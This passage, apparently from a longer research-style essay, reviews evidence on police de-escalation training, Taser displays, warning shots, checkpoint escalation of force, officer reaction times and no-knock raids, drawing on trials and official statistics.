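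Researchers who watched body-camera footage in Virginia Beach found that trained officers used more of the communication skills they had been taught, but force did not fall. In Tempe, Arizona, Michael White and colleagues also saw more use of the skills on camera. Trained officers there used force about as often as untrained ones but injured 58% fewer people. Talking may therefore make force milder when it doesn't prevent it, perhaps because people who have been listened to struggle less. However, the Tempe trial involved few officers, and no other trial has found this combination of results.

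The Camden result depends on the comparison. In a 2021 study, Li Sian Goh compared the Camden County police in New Jersey with 36 other large departments in the state and found 40% less force after the training than that comparison predicted. But when Goh compared individual officers, training had no significant effect on their serious uses of force. If the course had caused the drop, trained officers should have changed before their untrained colleagues. Trained officers may have influenced their partners, which would hide the effect in a comparison between the two, or something else may have been improving in Camden at the time. The second explanation is hard to rule out because the city had recently dissolved and replaced its police department.

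### Why the overall average is smaller

The results of a 2025 meta-analysis seem less encouraging. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings* (Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues, 2025) pooled 18 American studies for the American Institutes for Research. On average, police use of force was 11% lower after a reform (interval from 25% lower to 5% higher), and citizen complaints were 18% lower (interval from 39% lower to 12% higher). Neither result was statistically significant.

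These averages are weak evidence on whether officers should talk first, because they cover any reform meant to reduce force. Ten of the 18 studies tested body cameras, and others tested federal oversight, limits on Tasers or educational requirements for recruits. Only five tested training, and three of those, the Louisville, Tempe and Camden studies, were about de-escalation. The data also ended in 2021, before the Indianapolis trial began.

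The researchers reported a separate figure for training, a 5% reduction, but the interval ran from 27% lower to 23% higher. That range includes both an effect the size of the one in Indianapolis and a modest increase in force. The figure also combines force with complaints, and the training it covers includes a course in procedural justice, which teaches officers to treat people fairly, and one on officers' interactions with civilians.

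The two reviews also disagree about Tempe. Jefferys and colleagues say the trial found a reduction in force of roughly 30% to 50%, similar to Louisville's, while Engel and Cherkauskas report no overall difference in force and a 58% drop in injuries. Engel and Cherkauskas's later account is probably right, because it separates the two outcomes and notes that only some types of force differed.

The meta-analysis estimates that the next department to try a reform might see anything from a 35% reduction in force to a 22% increase. This range, called the *prediction interval*, may be the most useful result for a police chief. The eight training studies warrant similar caution. A department that adopts de-escalation training has a reasonable chance of using less force, but Cincinnati built its course on ICAT and saw no improvement.

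### Does talking put officers in danger?

When American police leaders began to promote de-escalation in the mid-2010s, some officers and trainers objected that it would get officers hurt. They argued that an officer who is trying to build rapport responds more slowly if the person attacks. This is the delay risk from the first section, applied to conversation, and the trials partly test it.

None of the five studies that measured officer injuries found a significant increase. In Louisville, officer injuries fell by 36%, although the interval around that estimate just includes no change. In Chicago, trained officers lost 48% fewer days to injuries on duty, but this count includes injuries unrelated to force. Tempe and Cincinnati found no clear difference. In England, Sanders, Bancroft and colleagues ran a stepped-wedge trial of a new national safety course for police, in which force fell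 with no added risk to officers, according to Tactical Science's *Training Changed. Force Dropped. No Added Risk to Officers*.

In Indianapolis, which gives the most precise estimate, incidents in which an officer was hurt rose by 3% in the first follow-up, with an interval from 11% fewer to 19% more. There were about 15 such incidents a month, so the interval runs from one or two fewer a month to about three more. A large increase is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

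Force fell by about a fifth while officer injuries stayed level, so each encounter that still ended in force was roughly 28% more likely to leave an officer hurt (1.03 divided by 0.80). This may only mean that officers resolved the easier cases by talking and the dangerous ones remained. But it would also happen if officers were waiting longer before using force and getting hurt as a result when talking failed. The Indianapolis records do not show which explanation is right, because they do not include how severe the injuries were or how each one happened. Engel and colleagues plan to study officer injuries further.

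The injury counts have other gaps. About 60% of the officer injuries in Louisville needed no medical attention, so the totals mostly reflect minor injuries. The objection is about rare stabbings and shootings, and even a department of 1,500 officers has too few of those for a trial to detect a change. The Louisville and Indianapolis counts also include only injuries in incidents where officers used force. Engel and Cherkauskas list results for officers and the people they confronted, but none for bystanders or victims, who may be the ones at risk while an officer keeps a safe distance and talks.

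ICAT's instructors teach officers to pause when it is safe and appropriate, and leave that judgement to the officer. The injury figures from these trials are therefore evidence about officers who talk when they think they have time. They do not show what would happen if an officer, or a machine, had to talk first to everyone who approached holding a knife.

### What the words themselves contribute

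Some evidence comes from *Escalated Police Stops of Black Men Are Linguistically and Psychologically Distinct in Their Earliest Moments* (Rho, Harrington and colleagues, 2023), which analysed body-camera footage of 577 traffic stops of Black drivers. A stop counted as escalated if it ended in an arrest, handcuffing or a search. Escalated stops differed from the others within the officer's first 45 words. The officer was more likely to open with a command and less likely to tell the driver the reason for the stop.

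The team then played the openings to Black men who did not know how the stops had ended. After hearing only the officer's first words, the listeners felt more negative about the stops that had escalated, worried more that the officer would use force, and predicted worse outcomes. A driver who hears "Hands on the wheel" knows what to do but has to guess what the officer intends. He has much less to guess about if the officer starts with "I stopped you because your brake light is out."

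This study cannot show that giving a reason prevents escalation. An officer who suspects a driver of carrying drugs may open with an order because he already plans to search the car, in which case the order didn't cause the search. An arrest or a search is also not the same as force. The listening experiment is better evidence of cause, but only for the effect of these openings on what listeners expect to happen next. The openings also differed in tone of voice as well as wording. To separate the effect of the reason, researchers would have to randomly assign officers to give one.

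No training trial has tested talking on its own. ICAT combines talk with distance, cover, planning, teamwork and a routine for making decisions, and officers use several of these at once. When Indianapolis officers listed their tactics in force reports, 95.5% recorded verbal commands or options, 45% had created distance, 34% had used a barrier and 34% had allowed extra time. Only 14% recorded compassion or empathy. If a man puts down his knife after an officer steps behind a barrier and asks his name, nobody can tell whether the question or the barrier made the difference, and the barrier may have made it possible to ask the question.

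Two of the courses came from the same company, Polis, one in Virginia Beach and the other in Fayetteville and Tucson. Neither reduced force, although the officers in Virginia Beach did communicate better. Force fell in Louisville, Indianapolis and Chicago, where officers also practised or discussed how to make decisions under pressure. Talk may work only alongside good tactics and judgement, but eight studies cannot settle this. Tempe and Cincinnati also combined communication with tactics and saw no overall drop in force, and the cities differed in many other ways.

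The effect of the announcement itself is even harder to isolate in these results. None of the researchers varied whether officers said what they were about to do, and an officer trained in ICAT may spend ten minutes asking questions without giving a warning. The drop in force in Louisville and Indianapolis is therefore evidence for a slower, better-planned approach in which officers talk and listen, not for warnings themselves.

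## Does showing or threatening force calm people or provoke them?

When talking fails, an officer who uses graduated force still has several steps to try before a gun. In the railway station, the man with the knife first sees a uniformed officer arrive, a step that police manuals call presence. The officer then orders him to put the knife down. If that fails, the officer draws a Taser, then fires it, and finally turns to a gun. Nobody touches the man until the Taser fires, so the earlier steps can work only by changing what he expects or how he feels.

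One prediction is that displaying a weapon deters people. A man holding a knife sees a Taser pointed at his chest, realises that keeping the knife will get him hurt, and gives it up. For this to work, he has to notice the Taser, recognise it, believe that the officer will use it, and believe that surrender will spare him. The opposite prediction is that displaying a weapon provokes people. Psychologists call the idea that the mere sight of a weapon makes people more aggressive the *weapons effect*. It goes back to a 1967 laboratory experiment by Leonard Berkowitz, in which people gave electric shocks with a rifle in view. A frightened man may also conclude that the officer will hurt him whatever he does, and strike first.

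A use-of-force continuum assumes that showing force calms people. If it mostly provokes them, climbing the steps one at a time creates the danger that justifies the next step. For example, a man holding a knife sees the officer's Taser, panics and raises the knife, and the officer now has good grounds to fire. The incident report would describe an orderly escalation from milder means, and a supervisor could not tell from it that one of those means had made things worse.

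### Most of the stun guns that officers draw are never fired

The case for deterrence rests largely on how seldom officers fire the stun guns they draw. Police in England and Wales must report every time they draw one, and the College of Policing's official guidance, *Conducted energy devices (Taser)* (2013, last updated October 2025), says use begins when an officer draws the device. The Home Office's *Police use of force statistics, England and Wales* (2025) can therefore count displays as well as shocks.

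In the year to March 2025, officers recorded using a stun gun in 33,421 reports, and said how they had used it in 32,819 of these. They discharged the weapon in 2,557 (8%). In the other 30,262 (92%), they only drew it, aimed it, made it spark, or put the red dot of its laser sight on the person. The proportions were the same the year before.

The Police Federation of England and Wales treats such figures as proof that displaying a Taser works, stating in *Federation responds to Cambridge University and City of London Police Taser research* that officers resolve 85% of incidents involving a Taser by "red dotting" the person. But a count of incidents in which officers didn't fire can't show that the display resolved them.

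The national figures can't show how often aiming a Taser makes people give in, because they include no comparison group of similar people who heard the order but saw no weapon. Suppose officers aim Tasers at 100 people and 92 give in without a shock. The display may have changed the outcome for all 92, or for only seven if the other 85 would have given in to a firm order alone.

These figures also do not show that the 92% complied. Each report covers one officer and one person, and the Home Office records only the highest level of stun-gun use in it. If two officers aim at the same man and only one fires, the statistics count one discharge and one non-discharge, even though the display failed. If an officer points the Taser, gets no response and then wrestles the man to the ground, that also counts as a non-discharge, and the published data do not link outcomes or injuries to particular tactics.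 If the display provokes the man into attacking and the officer fires, the report is counted in the 8%, but nothing in it marks the attack as provoked.

Whether officers use a weapon they have displayed depends heavily on their own threshold for using it. In the same year, police aimed firearms 6,884 times and fired them four times, so more than 99.9% of these displays ended without a shot from the officer who reported them. Officers have a much higher threshold for shooting someone than for shocking them, and will hold fire in many cases where the person has not yet obeyed. The gun figures are therefore weak evidence that a pistol calms people far more reliably than a Taser. In the nine reports of officers displaying a stun gun to a child under 11, none of the officers discharged it, and most would probably have held back whatever the child did.

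Officers also do not choose at random whom to draw on. Dymond's *Police Use of TASER* compared incidents in which officers drew a TASER with incidents in which they used handcuffs. The odds of drawing were higher when the person was Black or the officer was a man, and lower when the person was Asian or a child. If officers draw on some people more readily than the threat requires, many of those people would not have fought anyway, and their compliance makes drawing the weapon look more effective than it is.

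### What it takes for the red dot to work

Officers strongly believe in deterrence. For *Electric-Shock Weapons, Tasers and Policing* (2022), Dymond conducted more than 50 interviews with officers and trainers and watched Taser courses in three forces. One officer called the red dot the best thing about the weapon. Another said that merely recognising that an officer might be carrying a Taser changes people's state of mind.

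The trainers were more careful. One told a class that the red dot works only if officers make it work, and taught them to speak in a dominant way and aim high on the chest, where the person can see the dot. The display therefore depends on how the officer speaks and on how well the other person can see. Dymond mentions Colin Farmer, who was registered as blind or partially sighted and would have got very little warning from a red dot. An officer shocked him with a Taser while Farmer was walking with his cane.

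The Taser's short range creates a harder problem. The Tasers used in England and Wales when Dymond wrote had a maximum range of 6.4 or 7.6 metres, depending on the model and cartridge, and worked best from closer than that. The officer in the station is eight metres from the man with the knife, so the officer has to walk towards him to make the threat real, which is the opposite of what de-escalation courses teach. A Taser trainer told Dymond that the usual tactic with vulnerable people is to give them space, and that moving into Taser range could make an agitated person feel that the officer was closing in. If the person then lashes out, the approach may have provoked him more than the weapon did.

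A Taser may also fail. Dymond cites estimates from different police forces that it works in 55% to 80% of firings. A man who pulls out the probes and stays standing has learned that the weapon is less effective than the warning implied, and the officer is now close to him.

### The City of London experiment

The best test of provocation was an experiment with the City of London Police between June 2016 and June 2017, covering 5,981 incidents. Criminologists randomly assigned 400 frontline shifts to include an officer carrying a Taser and compared them with 400 shifts without one. *The "Less-Than-Lethal Weapons Effect"* (Ariel, Lawes and colleagues, 2019) reported that officers carrying Tasers used force at a rate 48% higher than officers on the comparison shifts. The rate was 19% higher among officers without Tasers who worked alongside them, and 23% higher across the whole police force.

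These increases were in force of every kind, including restraint, handcuffing and irritant spray. Officers drew a Taser only nine times and discharged it twice. The experiment therefore tested the effect of a weapon on an officer's belt, which belongs to the first step of the continuum. It gives almost no information about pointing a Taser at someone and telling him what will happen if he doesn't drop his knife. The London results are compatible with the Home Office's 92%, although the two are often set against each other, because a Taser could provoke people when holstered but still stop most of them when an officer aims it.

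Ariel's team argued that suspects who saw the Taser became more aggressive, and that officers responded with more force. The direct evidence that suspects became more aggressive is that they assaulted officers six times on Taser shifts and three times on the others. The University of Cambridge, where Ariel worked, said the researchers considered this doubling significant even though assaults are rare. The Police Federation called it a tiny number on which to base a massive assumption.

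A simple calculation supports the Federation. If Tasers made no difference, each of the nine assaults would be equally likely to fall on either kind of shift, like nine tosses of a coin. The chance of six or more falling on the Taser shifts would be 130/512, or about 25%, and the chance of a split at least that uneven in either direction would be about 51%. Arlin James Benjamin, a psychologist who studies the weapons effect, accepted in *Less than lethal weapons effect* (2020) that the finding was statistically significant, but he roughly estimated the effect size at 0.176 standard deviations, which is small, and doubted that it mattered in practice. He praised the researchers for studying the question outside the laboratory.

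Ariel argued that the police had not started the trouble, because suspects' injuries did not rise on the Taser shifts and complaints fell from nine to five. The complaints are too few to support this argument, since a split at least this uneven among 14 complaints would arise by chance about 42% of the time.

The increase in force is harder to dismiss, because the team found it statistically significant and saw it among officers with and without Tasers. But the sight of the weapon is only one possible cause. The Federation objected that supervisors send Taser officers to more dangerous calls. Random assignment balanced the shifts before they began, but it did not control which officers went to which calls afterwards. If dispatchers had only moved dangerous calls to Taser officers from others on the same shift, the officers without Tasers should have faced less danger and used less force,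 but they used more. The objection could still hold if officers with and without Tasers attended those calls together, or if Taser shifts took on work that would otherwise have gone to a firearms unit. Some officers in Dymond's interviews described taking on such work.

Carrying a Taser may also change the officer's own behaviour. Several officers told Dymond that it gave them the confidence to deal with people they would once have left until more units arrived. One said some colleagues with Tasers think they are "superhuman". An officer who goes in sooner will use force more often even if the suspect never notices the Taser.

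Carrying a stun gun does not make a robot more confident, so if the London result came from officers' confidence, it would not carry over to robots unless their software also made them approach people sooner. If it came from suspects seeing the weapon, a visibly armed robot might provoke them in the same way. Ariel proposed that officers hide their Tasers, and comparing them with officers whose Tasers are visible could separate the two explanations. If the officers with hidden Tasers used less force, the sight of the weapon would be the cause, whereas no difference would point to the officers or the calls they attended. The City force said it was looking into a different holster or position for the weapon.

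Finally, the Federation noted that the City force had fewer than 700 officers and an unusual job, policing a business district with a heavy emphasis on terrorism and economic crime. The Federation wanted a larger study across several forces before anyone hid a weapon that it regards as a visible deterrent.

### Officers' injuries do not settle the question

Dymond finds that most studies show fewer injuries to officers where stun guns are in use. If displaying or carrying the weapons provoked many attacks, one might expect forces that adopt them to see more injured officers. She counts *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force* (Ba and Grogger, 2018) among the studies showing fewer injuries. The paper uses a change in Chicago in March 2010, when the police department began issuing Tasers to patrol officers after largely restricting them to sergeants.

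But these studies measure the whole effect of having the weapon, including firing it. A Taser that brings a man to the ground from five metres can save an officer from a fight even if the sight of it made the man angrier. The two effects could also offset each other. Dymond describes American research by Paoline and colleagues in which officers were less likely to be hurt when they used a stun gun alone and more likely when they combined it with other force, though this may be because they combined them in the worst fights.

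Survey evidence has a similar weakness. *Policing With and Without Tasers* (2026) used a large 2019 survey of police in England and Wales and found that officers authorised to carry Tasers were more likely to report having been assaulted. Most of them work on the front line, where any officer is more likely to be attacked, so we can infer little from this about whether Tasers provoke attacks. The authorised officers, who have the most experience with Tasers, were also less confident than their colleagues that the weapon reduces assaults, and their opinions were more divided.

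### What happens when officers must report pointing a gun

Researchers can also study the display of force through American police departments that require a report whenever an officer points a gun at someone. Officers may still point a gun, but the rule makes doing so less convenient, and a supervisor may ask why they did it. Jennings and Rubado linked the rule to fewer deaths, and Engel and Cherkauskas cite a 2021 study by Shjarback and colleagues that found fewer police shootings in departments with such a rule.

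If pointing a gun usually persuades people to surrender, then under a rule that discourages it, fewer people should surrender, and shootings should rise or at least stay level. If shootings fall instead, officers were probably pointing guns in many encounters where the gun added danger. A drawn gun can add danger without provoking anyone. An officer with a finger near the trigger can fire in a fraction of a second at a man who reaches for his phone, while an officer with a holstered gun has to draw first and may see the phone in that time. An officer who expects to have to explain drawing a gun may also stay behind cover, where there is less need for one.

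The association does not establish any of this. The departments that introduced the rule may have been more careful about force in general, a problem that also affects the comparisons of warning rules. The reporting rule might also work by reminding officers that someone will review what they do, even if they display force just as often. To learn whether display itself was the problem, researchers would need to know how often officers pointed guns before the rule, but nobody recorded this until the rule required it.

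A causal result would show that officers were displaying their guns too freely, and that the unnecessary displays did more harm than the useful ones did good. It would not show that a drawn gun never deters, because a rule that discourages the least justified displays could reduce shootings even though the threat works on some determined attackers.

### Warning shots

A warning shot proves to a person who thinks the threat is a bluff that the gun is loaded and the officer is willing to fire. It also needs no shared language. But in the railway station, the bullet could glance off the concrete ceiling and hit the traveller on the bench. A second officer who hears the shot may also think that the man has a gun and open fire.

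For these reasons, many American departments have long banned warning shots, although the 2017 national consensus policy allows them under narrow conditions. In *Warning Shots Revisited*, Mulroy and Santiago (1998) argued for reconsidering the bans. They reviewed dozens of cases in which officers or civilians had fired a warning shot, and found that in the vast majority it worked and nobody fired again. Many involved people who had committed serious crimes and who stopped running and gave up after the shot.

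This is weak evidence. Mulroy and Santiago had dozens of cases, not a complete record of warning shots over a given period, and people are more likely to retell incidents that a warning shot ended neatly. Many of the suspects were fleeing. Since *Garner*, police may not shoot most people who are only running away, so a warning shot at a fleeing burglar threatens force the officer has no right to use. When a suspect is attacking someone, the threat is lawful, but the shot takes time and briefly draws the officer's aim away from the attacker. A warning shot is most useful in the fairly narrow range between these cases, where deadly force is already justified but can wait a second or two.

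Several European countries, including Germany, the Netherlands and Norway, allow warning shots despite the risk. German federal law requires officers to threaten to use firearms before shooting, and a warning shot counts as such a threat. Dutch officers must give a spoken warning before aimed fire. If necessary, they may fire a warning shot instead, but they must avoid endangering people and property as far as possible. German police fired 49 warning shots and 36 shots at people in 2011, killing six and wounding 15, according to official figures.

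German police thus fired more often to warn than to hit, in a country of about 80 million people. The figures show that a police service can permit warning shots without firing them constantly, which partly answers the fear that permission would lead to many stray bullets. They do not show that warning shots save lives. Far fewer people carry guns in Germany than in the United States, and German police recruits train for much longer, so German police would probably kill fewer people than American police even if they never fired a warning shot. The yearly total also does not show how many of the 49 people obeyed, or how many of the 36 aimed shots came after a warning shot had failed. There is no national count of warning shots by American police to compare with the German one.

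### Checkpoints in Iraq and Afghanistan

Soldiers at checkpoints used graduated force on a much larger scale, against people who often did not know what the steps meant. A car approaching an American position in Iraq might be carrying a suicide bomber or a family going home. The soldiers' procedure, called *escalation of force*, was to signal with signs, hand gestures, lights or lasers, then fire warning shots, then shoot at the tyres or engine, and finally shoot at the driver.

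These steps gave an innocent driver several chances to stop, but little time between them. A car travelling at 80 kilometres an hour covers 100 metres in four and a half seconds, so a driver who first noticed the soldiers at that distance had about a second for each step. At night a bright light could dazzle him without making it clear that he should brake. American soldiers use a raised fist to mean "stop", but an Iraqi motorist might not know that. The warning shot was the worst of these signals, because a driver who hears a shot in a city full of gunmen has good reason to speed away, and to the soldiers a car that sped up looked like a car bomb.

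One such shooting caused a dispute between the United States and Italy. On March 4, 2005, American soldiers on the road to Baghdad airport fired on a car carrying Giuliana Sgrena, an Italian journalist whom kidnappers had just released. The soldiers killed Nicola Calipari, the intelligence officer who had secured her freedom. American investigators concluded that the soldiers had shone a light and fired warning shots before firing at the car. Italian officials disputed that account and criticised the lack of signs marking the checkpoint. Both governments could agree that the people in the car were no threat and had not understood in time what the soldiers wanted.

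American commanders in Iraq later blamed these deaths on the procedure as well as on drivers' mistakes. They introduced clearer signs and better lights, placed obstacles to slow cars, and required an investigation whenever soldiers killed or wounded a civilian in this way. In 2006 they reported that civilian deaths in escalation-of-force shootings had fallen from about one a day the previous year to about one a week. The fall suggests that most of the earlier deaths were avoidable, but we cannot tell from it which changes worked, because they were made together and the war was changing too.

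Tighter rules had less effect in Afghanistan. Between the summer of 2009 and March 2010, international troops killed 30 Afghans and wounded 80 in shootings at checkpoints and from convoys. General Stanley McChrystal, their commander, told them that, as far as he knew, no one shot in these incidents had turned out to be a real threat.

Even when nearly all drivers understand the signals at a checkpoint, most of those who fail to stop can be harmless. Suppose 10,000 cars approach and one carries a bomber, who ignores every signal. If only 1% of the innocent drivers misunderstand the signals, about 100 harmless cars will also keep coming. A soldier who treats every car that fails to stop as an attack will then be wrong about 100 times for each time he is right. Better signals reduce the number of mistakes, but at these odds almost every innocent driver would have to understand them before failing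 to stop became good evidence of an attack. A concrete barrier that forces every car to slow to walking pace works even on drivers who misunderstand the signals, and it gives the soldier more time to tell innocent drivers from a bomber.

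## How much time does a warning cost, and how dangerous is the delay?

A spoken warning takes time, unlike a concrete barrier at a checkpoint, which gives a soldier extra seconds. The officer's warning in the railway station, "Police. Put the knife down or I will use the Taser", is eleven words long. The man has to hear it, understand it and obey, and the officer has to see whether he has obeyed. Reaction tests measure how long some of these steps take, and the others need a rough estimate.

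| Step | Seconds | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The officer notices the knife and decides to speak | 0.3–0.8 | Reaction tests |
| The officer says the sentence | 3–4 | Three to four words a second |
| The man takes in the last words | 0.5–1 | Estimate |
| The man puts the knife down | 1–2 | Estimate |
| The officer sees whether he has obeyed | 0.4–0.6 | Reaction tests |
| The officer fires if he has not | 0.1–1.5 | Weapon already aimed, or still in its holster |

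The whole sequence takes five to ten seconds, and the warning takes about five to eight of those. The estimates for the man assume that he is sober, speaks English and is listening.

The reaction times come from simpler tasks. *Reasonableness and Reaction Time* (Blair, Pollock and colleagues, 2011) describes tests in Tempe, Arizona, in which officers fired an average of 0.31 seconds after a light came on. They took 0.23 seconds to notice the light and decide, and 0.08 seconds to pull the trigger. When officers had to interpret several rows of lights, they took 0.56 seconds. In an experiment that made the decision slightly more complex, 9% fired when they should not have. *Action vs. Reaction*, published by Lexipol, a company that sells police policies and training, assumes 0.83 seconds for an undistracted officer who immediately recognises a gun coming up.

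The man could reach the officer before the end of the sentence. In 1983 Dennis Tueller, a police instructor in Salt Lake City, found that a person could run 21 feet (6.4 metres) in about 1.5 seconds, roughly the time an officer needed to draw and fire. At that speed the man would cover the eight metres in just under two seconds.

But the officer doesn't have to finish speaking. If the man charges at the second word, an officer with a weapon ready can stop talking and fire. So the danger of a warning depends less on its length than on whether the officer can still stop an attack once it starts.

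### Can an officer who waits still fire first?

Blair's team tested this with training pistols that fired wax-filled bullets. Twenty-four people from a tactical police training class, nearly all of them serving officers, played the officers, and 30 people, nearly all of them students with no police experience, played the suspects. Officer and suspect stood ten feet (three metres) apart in the classrooms of an abandoned school. The officer turned with his gun already aimed and ordered the suspect to put the gun down. The suspect held it either pointing at the floor or against his or her own head. The researchers had randomly assigned four in five suspects to try to shoot the officer and the rest to surrender.

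On average, suspects fired 0.38 seconds after their gun hand first moved, and officers fired 0.39 seconds after that same movement. In the 159 timed exchanges, the suspect fired first in 49%, the officer in 39%, and both at once in 12%. Officers hit the suspect 88% of the time, but suspects hit the officer in half of the exchanges. The direction in which the suspect had been pointing the gun made no clear difference.

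An officer has to see the suspect's movement, interpret it and choose a response, while the suspect has already chosen. Blair and colleagues cite laboratory work by Andrew Welchman and others, in which people who reacted to a rival pressed a row of buttons 21 milliseconds faster than the person who moved first, but still usually lost because they needed more than 200 milliseconds to start.

The team considered this a best case for the officers, who were experienced, standing still in good light and expecting a gun. The suspects could also have fired sooner without raising the pistol to eye level. But the suspects knew that wax bullets would not kill them, and a real person with a gun aimed at his chest may hesitate. The team timed the exchanges from video at 30 frames a second, which is too coarse for the 0.01-second difference between the averages to be meaningful.

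An officer who aims in silence and waits faces the same 0.38 seconds as one who aims and talks. Either officer can avoid this contest only by firing before the suspect moves. In this experiment, an officer who did that would have shot the suspect in all 48 encounters in which the suspect was about to surrender. None of the actual officers fired in those encounters.

Blair and colleagues reject a policy of shooting everyone who holds a gun and disobeys, and recommend distance and cover instead. But they argue that an officer at close range, without cover, may reasonably shoot a suspect who has ignored repeated orders to drop a gun. Their experiment only partly supports this argument. It shows how quickly such a suspect could shoot, but not how likely he is to try, because the researchers decided who would attack.

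The experiment also leaves out the attacks that matter most for a warning. The team discarded 23 exchanges because the suspect fired before the officer had finished the first command, so we can't tell from the timings whether speaking makes an officer slower to react.

### What a tenth of a second can prevent

In the Texas experiment the officers could see the gun, but officers on the street often can't tell what a person is holding. In El Cajon, California, in 2016, an officer aimed his gun at Alfred Olango while ordering him to take his hand out of his pocket. Olango suddenly pulled out a vaping device and pointed it at an officer with both hands, and the officer shot him dead. The order itself added to the danger, because obeying it quickly looks much like drawing a gun.

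*"Engineering Resilience" Into Split-Second Shoot/No Shoot Decisions* (Taylor, 2021) discusses this case and gives figures for similar mistakes. The Los Angeles police classed 30 of their 211 shootings between 2013 and 2017 as responses to a threat that did not exist. In Philadelphia, such mistakes accounted for 35 of 385 cases between 2007 and 2013.

In *Study: Muzzle position can have major impact on shooting decisions*, Remsberg describes how Taylor tested whether officers would make fewer of these mistakes if they held their guns lower. After a dispatcher told them that a prowler seemed to have a gun, 313 officers from 23 agencies each stood in front of a screen, holding a laser pistol. The man on the screen kept his hands in his pockets for six seconds, then quickly pulled out either a gun or a mobile phone and pointed it at the officer. Taylor randomly assigned both the object and the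 starting position of the officer's gun.

| Starting position of the officer's gun | Average time to fire at the man with a gun | Officers who shot the man with a phone |
|---|---|---|
| Aimed at the man | 0.51 seconds | 64% |
| Level with the breastbone | 0.55 seconds | Over 50% |
| Level with the navel | 0.62 seconds | 30% |

Lowering the gun to the navel added 0.11 seconds and prevented 34 mistaken shootings for every 100 men with phones. If Taylor divided the officers evenly, each combination of position and object had only about 52 officers, which gives a rough 95% interval of 16 to 52 fewer mistakes per 100. Every officer who faced a gun fired, so the lower position did not make anyone miss a real threat. The error rates for the highest and lowest positions come from Wyoming Public Media (2020), and the time for the middle position comes from American Cop, a magazine for police.

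Taylor suggests that officers with raised guns see less of the suspect because their arms and weapon block the view. Officers who start with the gun lowered may also have time to identify the object while raising the gun.

Remsberg calls the lost time "minuscule", which is true for most encounters but not for a gunfight. In Blair's exchanges, the gap between the two shots had a standard deviation of 0.11 seconds. If the gaps followed a bell curve, firing 0.11 seconds later would have cut the officers' chance of firing first from a little under half to about one in seven. Firing first did not protect officers very well, since the suspect usually had time to shoot too, but an officer who can already see a gun has good reason not to give up that tenth of a second. When the man's hands are hidden, the better view is probably worth more than the lost time.

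Taylor's study measures what officers lose by holding a weapon back while they talk. It can't show whether talking helps, because the man on the screen drew after six seconds whatever the officer said. Taylor thinks a lowered gun may help officers communicate, since the suspect can see their faces, but advises departments not to restrict officers to one gun position until there is more research.

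### Police raids without a warning

Police enter without warning in some raids. American officers with a search warrant must normally knock, say who they are and wait before they break down the door. In 2003 the U.S. Supreme Court accepted a wait of 15 to 20 seconds. A judge can waive the announcement by issuing a *no-knock warrant* if officers reasonably suspect that announcing themselves would be dangerous or would let someone destroy evidence.

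In *‘Knock and Announce’*, from the Minnesota policy group American Experiment, a former tactical commander argues for surprise on the grounds that people who know the police are outside have time to fetch a gun. In 14 years and several hundred no-knock entries, suspects shot at his team three times, always after something had alerted them. Colleagues told him that after the team stopped making such entries, people failed to open the door nearly 70% of the time, and one man dived out of a window holding an automatic handgun. These are one team's recollections, and he doesn't say how often alerted suspects did not shoot.

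A surprise raid can turn a harmless resident into an armed opponent. *Door-Busting Drug Raids Leave a Trail of Blood* (Sack, 2017) describes people who woke to the sound of a breaking door, mistook the officers for robbers and reached for a weapon. Ray Rosas wounded three officers, but a Texas jury acquitted him of attempted capital murder because it concluded that he did not know whom he was shooting at.

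Nickeas's *There's a growing consensus in law enforcement over no-knock warrants* describes the death of Amir Locke in Minneapolis in February 2022. Officers looking for evidence against his cousin entered the apartment before 7 a.m., saying "police" and "search warrant" as they came in. Within seconds, one of them shot Locke as he emerged from under a blanket on a couch, holding a handgun. The announcement gave Locke almost no time to wake up, understand it and put the gun down. Prosecutors found the shooting justified.

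The best-known figures come from Sack's investigation for The New York Times, which counted 81 civilians and 13 officers who died in forced-entry searches from 2010 to 2016. Of these, 47 civilians and five officers died in announced searches, and 31 civilians and eight officers died in no-knock searches. The type of search was unclear for the other three civilians.

Both sides use these numbers, but nobody knows how many searches of each kind police carried out. Announced searches led to 52 deaths and no-knock searches to 39, so announced searches were safer per search only if police carried out over a third more of them. In Utah, one of the few states that collected data, about 40% of the warrants that tactical teams served in 2014 and 2015 were no-knocks. If that share held nationally, no-knock searches were about 12% deadlier overall and 2.4 times as deadly for officers. The 12% difference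 is too small to mean much, and the figure for officers is based on only 13 deaths.

Police may also choose no-knock warrants for more dangerous suspects, which would make surprise look worse than it is. Many "announced" raids give almost no warning. A Georgia judge told Sack that officers shout either just before or just after they break down the door. We therefore can't learn much about the effect of a proper wait by comparing the two kinds of warrant.

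American Experiment argues that no-knock entries are very safe, because the 39 deaths came from an estimated 140,000 entries, or about one in 3,600. The rate appears higher in Minnesota's official counts. Officers there made 63 no-knock entries in 2022, and one person died, according to the Minnesota Department of Public Safety's *2022 No-Knock Warrant Annual Report to the Legislature*. In 2023 they made 14 entries, and another person died, according to the department's figures. The Minnesota Bureau of Criminal Apprehension's *2025 No-Knock Warrant Annual Report to the Legislature* (2026) lists five entries in 2024 and four in 2025, none of them fatal. American Experiment also counts 54 entries and no deaths in 2021, but it treats 2021 as a full year, although the state's reporting law took effect only that September.

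That makes two deaths in 140 entries, or one in 70. Two deaths are too few for a reliable rate, but even the bottom of the 95% interval, about one in 580, is six times the national figure. Either Minnesota's raids were unusually dangerous or the estimate of 140,000 is much too high.

No-knock entries almost disappeared in Minnesota within three years. If surprise protects officers, more of them should have been harmed in the announced searches that replaced those entries. This is hard to check because the state collects injury data only when police applied for a no-knock warrant, so its reports omit most of those searches. The Council on Criminal Justice's *No-Knock Warrants and Police Raids* (January 2021) found no study of whether bans reduce deaths or injuries.

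Many police leaders have nevertheless turned against the tactic. Thor Eells, who ran the National Tactical Officers Association, told Nickeas that officers who go through a door enter a "fatal funnel", where someone inside can hit them by firing blindly. He preferred to arrest the suspect away from home, or to surround the house and call the person out. Surrounding the house gives the suspect a warning that can last for hours while the officers stay behind cover. The suspect may destroy some evidence in that time, but Eells pointed out that a handgun can't easily be destroyed in a house.

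### When waiting is dangerous

Waiting is most dangerous when an attack has already begun. Blair and Duron (2022), in *How police officers are shot and killed during active shooter events*, found that a police officer is shot in about one in six events where someone is actively trying to kill civilians. An officer who stopped to talk might be safer, but more civilians could die. The FBI counted only 48 such events in the United States in 2023.

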